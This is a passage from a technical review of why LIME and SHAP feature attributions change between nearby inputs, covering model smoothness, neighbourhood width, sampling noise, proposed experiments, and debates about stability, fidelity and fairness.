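With $t=0.1$, its output never differs from the true maximum by more than 0.07, and its predictions for the two inputs are still equal. The table gives the ratios without sampling noise:

| Model | SHAP, zero baseline | LIME, width 1 | LIME, width 0.1 | LIME, width 0.01 |
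|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.0 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 52 |
| Smoothed maximum | 1.0 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Smoothing the model cuts LIME's ratio by 90% at the narrowest width, by about a third at a width of 0.1, and by almost nothing at a width of 1. It has no effect on SHAP's ratio, because the difference between the two SHAP scores depends on the model's output at points such as $(1,0)$ and $(0,\,0.99)$, which are far from the kink.

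Smoothness is hard to change alone in real models, because training a network differently can also change its accuracy, the range of its outputs, the features it relies on and even the sampling noise. Agarwal and colleagues compared two versions of their bankruptcy network, one with 96% accuracy after 60 rounds of training and one with 86% after 16. Continuous LIME needed more samples to give stable explanations of the less accurate version.

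### Why no cause has a fixed share

The model's share of the increase from 0.56, for the smoothed model at a width of 1, to 52, for the true maximum at a width of 0.01, depends on which change is made first. If the kink is restored first, the ratio doesn't change, so narrowing the neighbourhood accounts for the whole increase and the model's share is zero. If the neighbourhood is narrowed first, the ratio rises to 5.0, and restoring the kink adds the other 47, which makes the model's share 91%.

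Both calculations are correct. The large ratio requires both the kink and the narrow neighbourhood, because a wide neighbourhood averages over the kink. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, would assign about 46% to the model, but that figure would change with a different starting width or amount of smoothing.

### Retraining the model or rerunning SHAP

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (January 2026) compares two sources of variation on four datasets with five types of model. One random seed controls model training, and another controls which 100 rows form SHAP's background data. The researchers varied one seed at a time over five runs and compared all ten pairs of explanations for each test input.

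On the two small datasets (392 and 988 people), retraining the model generally changed KernelSHAP's explanations more than redrawing the background did. On the two large ones (about 45,000 people each), redrawing the background changed them more. A plausible reason is that models trained on more data differ less from one another, while a background of 100 rows stays equally noisy, but four datasets are too few to confirm this.

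Across the datasets, uncertain predictions usually had less stable explanations, but on the larger credit dataset the reverse was true for several types of model. One loan applicant's explanation was unstable even though the model predicted a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

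The study does not test every combination of the two seeds, so it can't measure an interaction between them. The background seed also does not fully control which feature subsets KernelSHAP samples. This matters most for the German credit data, where KernelSHAP evaluates 1,024 of 65,536 possible subsets.

The larger limitation for input-side instability is that the study never changes the input. Lin and colleagues treat changes in the input and changes in the model as separate problems and bound each separately. Two equally smooth models can rely on different features, so a large difference in explanations after retraining is weak evidence of how much either model's explanations vary between neighbouring inputs.

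### Rounding a feature

Patel's study of November 2026 compares the effect of rounding people's ages with the noise between repeat runs, using a random forest that predicts income. The table shows the typical change in the score for age, divided by the typical change between two ordinary runs:

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
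| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Rounding can still affect LIME when the value is below 1. Only the rounding comparison used shared draws, so a low value means that a user comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not tell the effect from noise. If each explanation had used new draws, noise would have made up very roughly 9% of LIME's squared change with three equal-width bands and more than 99% with ten. Both cases use the same model, explainer and feature, and differ only in the size of the change.

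Rounding changed the forest's predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed more than it did in 95% of ordinary repeat runs. The ranking of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 in every condition. In the maximum example, by contrast, a very small change in the scores switched the top feature.

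Patel gives three possible reasons for KernelSHAP's larger response, and the experiment can't separate them:

- SHAP scores must add up to the change in the prediction, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it.
- LIME fits one straight line across several age bands, which may average out the steps between them.
- LIME's noise may hide an effect of similar size.

The first reason has some support. People whose predicted probability changed more also tended to have larger changes in their SHAP score for age, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was only about 0.10. Patel proposes testing the second reason, that averaging hides the effect, by narrowing LIME's kernel. If this reason is correct, the effect should appear once the neighbourhood is narrower than an age band.

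Patel also proved that, for KernelSHAP, rounding age inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original model with a rounded input and a rounded background. The KernelSHAP experiment therefore changes the input and the neighbourhood together. Explaining the rounded input with the original background would separate their effects. The equivalence does not hold for LIME, which draws its samples from the original ages, so for LIME the study changes the function being explained and not the input.

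### How far apart the scores are

In August 2026, Conti and colleagues proposed attribution separability, which compares the distributions of two features' scores over many runs on one input. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with a gap $\Delta$ between their means and the same standard deviation $s$, it is

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2s}$$

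Conti and colleagues treated the order of two features as reliable if $d$ was at least 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations.

Applied to the maximum example, with noise of 0.02 per score, the formula gives almost the reverse of the Lipschitz result:

| LIME width | Separability at each input | Ratio between the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 52 |

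At a width of 0.01, practically every run puts the first feature on top at $(1,\,0.99)$ and the second feature on top at $(0.99,\,1)$. The ranking is reliable at each input but reverses between them. Separability measures the noise across repeated runs relative to the gaps between scores, so it can't detect instability caused by changes in the input.

Low separability can occur because two features really are almost equally important, even if the explainer isn't noisy. Conti and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. When they narrowed the range of the true coefficients from 0.4–1 to 0.8–1, LIME could reliably order fewer features.

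The study also compares four types of model. On heart disease data, SHAP reliably ranked at least as many features as LIME for 74% of inputs with a random forest and 97% with logistic regression. The type of model matters, but these two differ in much more than smoothness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

### What the studies leave out

None of these studies splits input-side instability among all three causes. The table shows what each one varies, including two earlier studies that come closer because they compare neighbouring inputs directly:

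| Study | Input | Model | Neighbourhood | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* | Unchanged | Retrained | Several ways of choosing the background | Repeat runs |
| Patel | Rounded, for KernelSHAP | Main forest unchanged, but age rounded before it | Background rounded, for KernelSHAP | Repeat runs and shared draws |
| Conti and colleagues | Unchanged | Four types | Unchanged | Repeat runs |
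| Lin and colleagues, wine data | Small random changes | Five levels of weight decay | Three ways to replace features | All feature subsets evaluated |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Small random changes | Two levels of training | Three widths | Different sample sizes |

Lin and colleagues tested every level of weight decay with every replacement method, so their design could reveal an interaction between the model and the neighbourhood. But they did not calculate each cause's share, and they removed subset sampling instead of measuring its contribution. Agarwal and colleagues varied all three causes, but one at a time and only for continuous LIME and SmoothGrad.

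In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had already distinguished LIME's random sampling from its settings as sources of instability, but they did not report how much each contributed or compare neighbouring inputs.

### An experiment that would separate all three

A full experiment would combine the four comparisons:

1. **Choose the inputs.** Take pairs of inputs at set distances, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, before computing any explanations. A search for the worst neighbour would tend to select chance differences.
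2. **Train the models.** Use one type of model at several levels of smoothness, with similar accuracy and output range. Train each version several times, so that chance differences between models don't look like an effect of smoothness.
3. **Vary the neighbourhood.** For LIME, switch the bins on and off and use several widths. For SHAP, which needs a separate analysis, use several ways of replacing removed features.
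4. **Repeat the runs.** Explain every input with two independent random seeds, and use the same two seeds for both inputs in a pair.

Running the explainer with two random seeds on each input is enough to measure the sampling noise and remove it. The difference between the two runs on the same input measures the noise. Each seed also gives a difference between the explanations of the two inputs in a pair. Multiplying the two seeds' differences and averaging the products over many pairs removes the noise.

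Without the second run, we can't separate variation between runs from the effect of the changed input. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how prompt changes affect a language model's answers, has this limitation because it uses only one run for each combination of question and prompt change. The paper acknowledges this.

The experiment would not need much computing power. With 100 inputs, three neighbours for each, 15 trained models, four neighbourhoods and two seeds, it would require 48,000 explanations. Patel computed about 12,000 in roughly an hour on 12 processor cores, so the experiment would take about four hours with a similar model.

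After the noise is removed, an analysis of variance can divide the remaining variation into parts due to the model, the neighbourhood and their interaction. For the ratios for the true and smoothed maximum at widths of 1 and 0.01, the shares are 29% for the model, 41% for the neighbourhood and 29% for the interaction. With widths of 1 and 0.1, they are about 5%, 89% and 5%. The shares depend on the settings as well as the explainer, so a study would have to report them separately for each distance and range of widths.

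A similar analysis in another field shows the same dependence. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) splits the variance of automated interpretability scores among five sources. These scores rate machine-written descriptions of what parts of a language model respond to. For one type of score, paraphrasing accounts for 57% of the variance with one language model and 29% with another, though the 95% confidence intervals are wide (38–80% and 15–46%). For another type, it accounts for only about 5% with either model.

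## Whether an explanation should be steadier than the model

Knowing what causes instability doesn't settle whether to remove it. Researchers disagree about that, largely because they want explanations for different purposes.

### The case for requiring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two arguments for stable explanations in their 2018 workshop paper. The first is that an explanation that is valid at a point should stay roughly constant around it. The second is that if people want to make predictions with a simple local model instead of the complex one, the simple model has to work for nearby inputs too.

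The second argument becomes precise when the scores are the model's exact slopes. If the slopes change by at most $K$ times the distance between inputs, then using the slopes at $x$ to predict the model's output at a distance $\delta$ gives an error of at most $K\delta^2/2$. At a distance of 0.1, this limit is 0.02 if $K=4$ and 0.5 if $K=100$. The Lipschitz ratio therefore shows how far a user can rely on the explanation. But the error comes from the model's curvature, so smoothing the scores would not remove it.

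Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, adds that people measure inputs with limited precision. If an explanation changes when the inputs vary within their margin of error, it depends partly on measurement error.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains. Their example is an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise matters for some images but not others. They think an explanation used for debugging should probably include the noise, but one used to understand the phenomenon behind the data should include only the features that the model uses consistently, and so may have to be more stable than the model.

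### The case against

An explainer that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz ratio of zero. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call this a "vacuous constant explanation". They pair stability with a second measure, infidelity, which tests how well the scores predict changes in the model's output. If $I$ is a random change to the input, then

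$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}E(x)-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

and zero is a perfect result. For the model $5x_1+2x_2$, an explainer that always returns $(5,2)$ and one that always returns $(0,0)$ are equally stable. If each feature changes independently with variance $s^2$, the first has an infidelity of 0 and the second $29s^2$.

A wide neighbourhood also produces stability, by averaging away local behaviour. Take the earlier model that returns the larger of two features, at the input $(1,\,0.99)$. The exact slopes are $(1,0)$, while continuous LIME with a width of 1 returns roughly $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The table gives the infidelity of each as a multiple of $s^2$, rounded to one decimal place:

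| Scores | Small changes, $s=0.001$ | Large changes, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, exact slopes | 0 | 1.0 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$, wide neighbourhood | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(0,0)$, no information | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model's exact slopes predict the effect of small input changes perfectly, but for large changes they do no better than setting every slope to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the real tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood.

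Stability and fidelity can improve together. Yeh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs lowers both its sensitivity and its infidelity. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) fitted explanations to the worst case over a set of altered inputs, and reported more stability with no loss of fidelity on the original data. But the result can depend on the test. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths attributions by approximating their median over altered inputs. This slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explainers on traditional measures but raised it considerably on the paper's own robust versions of those measures.

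#### When the model changes its reasoning

Sometimes a stable explanation would be wrong. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, describe two inputs that differ only in the feature at the root of a decision tree. The tree sends them down different branches, where different rules apply, so their explanations should differ. Zhou et al. also grant that explanations which change slowly are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct.

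Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether similar inputs with the same predicted class can involve different reasoning. They built a two-stage sentiment classifier for the test rather than use an explainer, since the reliability of explainers was the point in dispute. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second classifies the sentence using only those words. They then replaced up to 10% of the words with close synonyms and searched for versions that kept the predicted class but changed the selection.

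For 31.8% of the sentences, a version was found in which the classifier used none of the originally selected words or their synonyms. With up to 20% of the words replaced, the figure was 50.5%. In these cases, a faithful explanation would have to change completely between the original sentence and the altered version.

The search targeted worst cases, and a classifier that must select a few words may be less stable than one that uses the whole sentence. Keeping the predicted class the same is also a weaker condition than keeping the probabilities almost identical, as in some of the 2018 examples. The experiment shows that stability can conflict with correctness, but not how often this happens for LIME and SHAP on ordinary models.

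Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist small input changes, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps make it more likely that instability in an explanation comes from the explainer rather than the model.

### Finding a bug in a model

Bhatt reports that organisations use explanations internally for debugging. Instability that comes from the model is useful for this purpose, because an abrupt change in the scores may show where the fault is. But sampling noise and jumps at LIME's bin edges lead developers to look for faults that don't exist.

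Smoothing can hide a real fault. Suppose a coding error raises a model's risk score by 0.3 for everyone between their 40th and 41st birthdays. For someone who has just turned 40, continuous LIME gives age a slope of about 0.21 per year with a width of half a year, but 0.00006 with a width of ten years. At the larger width, the explanations would be almost the same for every customer and would not reveal the error.

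Hancox-Li thinks debugging often requires knowing more than what the model does. Developers also use explanations to decide which data to collect and how to combine features in the next version. For those decisions, they need to know which patterns are real, and an influence that disappears after a tiny change in the input is a poor guide.

### Giving an applicant reasons for a decision

Khan and colleagues give the example of two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis. A clinician would expect the same factors to explain both predictions. Credit applicants might reasonably expect this too. If two nearly identical applicants receive different reasons, at least one may spend months improving something that matters little. An applicant who reapplies with slightly different figures may also find that the earlier advice no longer holds.

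Hancox-Li points out that people often take an explanation of a refusal as a justification for it. This creates a moral hazard when several explanations are equally defensible, because an organisation can choose the most acceptable one. Hancox-Li describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a model that recommends whether to grant bail. Participants found explanations that left out factors such as race and gender much more acceptable, although all the explanations matched the model about equally well. Unstable scores give a lender a similar choice, since it could try different random seeds or round the applicant's income differently.

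The lender should remove sampling noise from an explanation because it gives the applicant no useful information. But if the model itself is unstable, and a difference of a few pounds in income changes the real basis of a decision, a smoothed explanation hides something the applicant could fairly challenge. It is better to change the model, for example with weight decay, or to tell the applicant that the case is close to a threshold.

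### Drawing a scientific conclusion

Hancox-Li's argument for stability is strongest when researchers want to learn about the world. A result is more credible if several partly independent methods reach it. If three fully independent methods each had a 20% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. LIME and SHAP aren't independent in this way when they explain the same model, because both would describe any false pattern the model had learned.

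Stability under small input changes is not enough for a scientific conclusion, because a very smooth model can consistently rely on the wrong feature. Hancox-Li cites work by Dong and Rudin, who compared many almost equally accurate models of the COMPAS data on reoffending. Models that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. Each model could have perfectly stable explanations and still support a different conclusion.

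Disagreement between equally accurate models is the most informative kind of instability here, because it shows what cannot be determined from the data. A jump between neighbouring inputs is usually an artefact, but it deserves attention if separately trained models all change at the same place, as models of road accidents might near freezing point.

Generalising from one explanation is also risky, even if that explanation is stable. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah used SHAP to explain a model that classifies film reviews. In one review, the word "memorable" scored 0.48. Among words with a more positive meaning, only 3.1% scored at least as high. The range had to run from −0.01 to 1 to cover about 90% of these words.

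### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own solution was to build stability into the model. Their self-explaining neural network calculates its prediction, in the simplest case, as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where each $h_i(x)$ is a concept, either an input feature or a pattern that the network learns. Another part of the network calculates the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$ separately for each input. These coefficients are the explanation, so there is no sampling noise and no neighbourhood to choose.

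Without further restrictions, the coefficients could change arbitrarily between inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training. If the concepts are the input features, the penalty is proportional to $\lVert\nabla f(x)-\theta(x)\rVert$. By the product rule,

$$\nabla f(x)-\theta(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\nabla\theta_i(x)$$

so the penalty measures how much of the model's slope comes from changes in the coefficients. A heavier penalty favours steadier coefficients but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

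*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats the sensitivity of such a model and of its explanation as the same thing, because the model is its own explanation. However, the coefficients can change abruptly even when the prediction hardly changes. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two features can be written as $\theta(x)\cdot x$, with coefficients $(1,0)$ where the first feature is larger and $(0,1)$ where the second is. The slopes equal the coefficients on both sides of the line where the features are equal, so the penalty is zero there, yet the coefficients switch completely at the line. A real network would switch continuously, but the change could still be very steep.

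Learned concepts can also make explanations unstable. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports that small, deliberate changes to the input could substantially alter the explanation without changing the output. The concepts were unstable even though the coefficients applied to them were stable.

Self-explaining networks also replace the original model, so they are no help to someone who must explain a model already in use.

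### Reporting uncertainty with the scores

Another response is to leave the explanation as it is and show how much it varies. Repeat runs can provide an interval for each score, but it covers only sampling noise. In the earlier loan-approval tree, the exact SHAP scores for income and savings changed from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each when savings rose from 29,900 to 30,100. Repeat runs would give an interval of zero width at both savings levels.

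The lender would have to recalculate the scores for other plausible inputs to capture this kind of instability. If the balance varies by 200 from day to day, the applicant could receive ranges of 0.5 to 1 for income and 0 to 0.5 for savings. These ranges address Hancox-Li's concern about measurement error without hiding the threshold. But computing them takes many more model queries, and reporting only the two ends would not show that the scores jump between them.

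Users may not welcome the extra information. Lakkaraju and Bastani also built a tool that let participants explore several explanations of a model, and Hancox-Li reports that most participants didn't trust it. Hancox-Li still thinks a summary of how much a feature's importance varies across equally accurate models would give people affected by a decision a fuller picture. An interval for a single model cannot show that variation.

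### Stability for different groups of people

Average stability can hide differences between groups. In May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard proposed a measure in *GESD* called group-level explanation stability disparity. They average the SHAP and LIME attributions for each person in a sample, then do the same for altered copies of that person's data, made by adding noise to some features and replacing others with a baseline such as the dataset average.

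A person's stability is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average total change in that person's scores. For two groups, GESD is the difference between their average stabilities. If $\Delta$ were 0.25 for everyone in one group and 0.33 for everyone in the other, the stabilities would be 0.80 and 0.75, and GESD would be 0.05.

Popoola and Sheppard used 100 samples per dataset. On data about reoffending, they tested whether stability differed between two groups and obtained these p-values:

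| Model | SHAP | LIME | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Neural network | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Used alone, SHAP showed no significant gap for either model, while LIME showed one for both. Popoola and Sheppard take this as a reason to combine explainers. But they didn't run either explainer twice on the same input, so LIME's gap may partly reflect a difference in sampling noise. A standard correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0083, and only the neural network's LIME and combined results meet it, the LIME result barely.

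The altered copies could also create a gap between groups, because replacing a feature with the dataset average is a bigger change for someone far from that average. A group whose members are unusual in the data could therefore receive a lower stability score even if the explainer responded equally to equal changes. Popoola and Sheppard say they keep the changes small enough to leave the prediction nearly the same, but their published algorithm has no step that checks this.

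They also write that no earlier work explicitly considered the fairness of explanations, but Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues had already set out to measure it in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022).

A real gap in explanation stability between groups would matter most where people act on the reasons they receive, because one group would get less dependable advice. Drawing more samples would close a gap caused by sampling noise. If the gap came from the model, more samples would only give a more precise estimate of it, and closing it would require changing the model or its training data.
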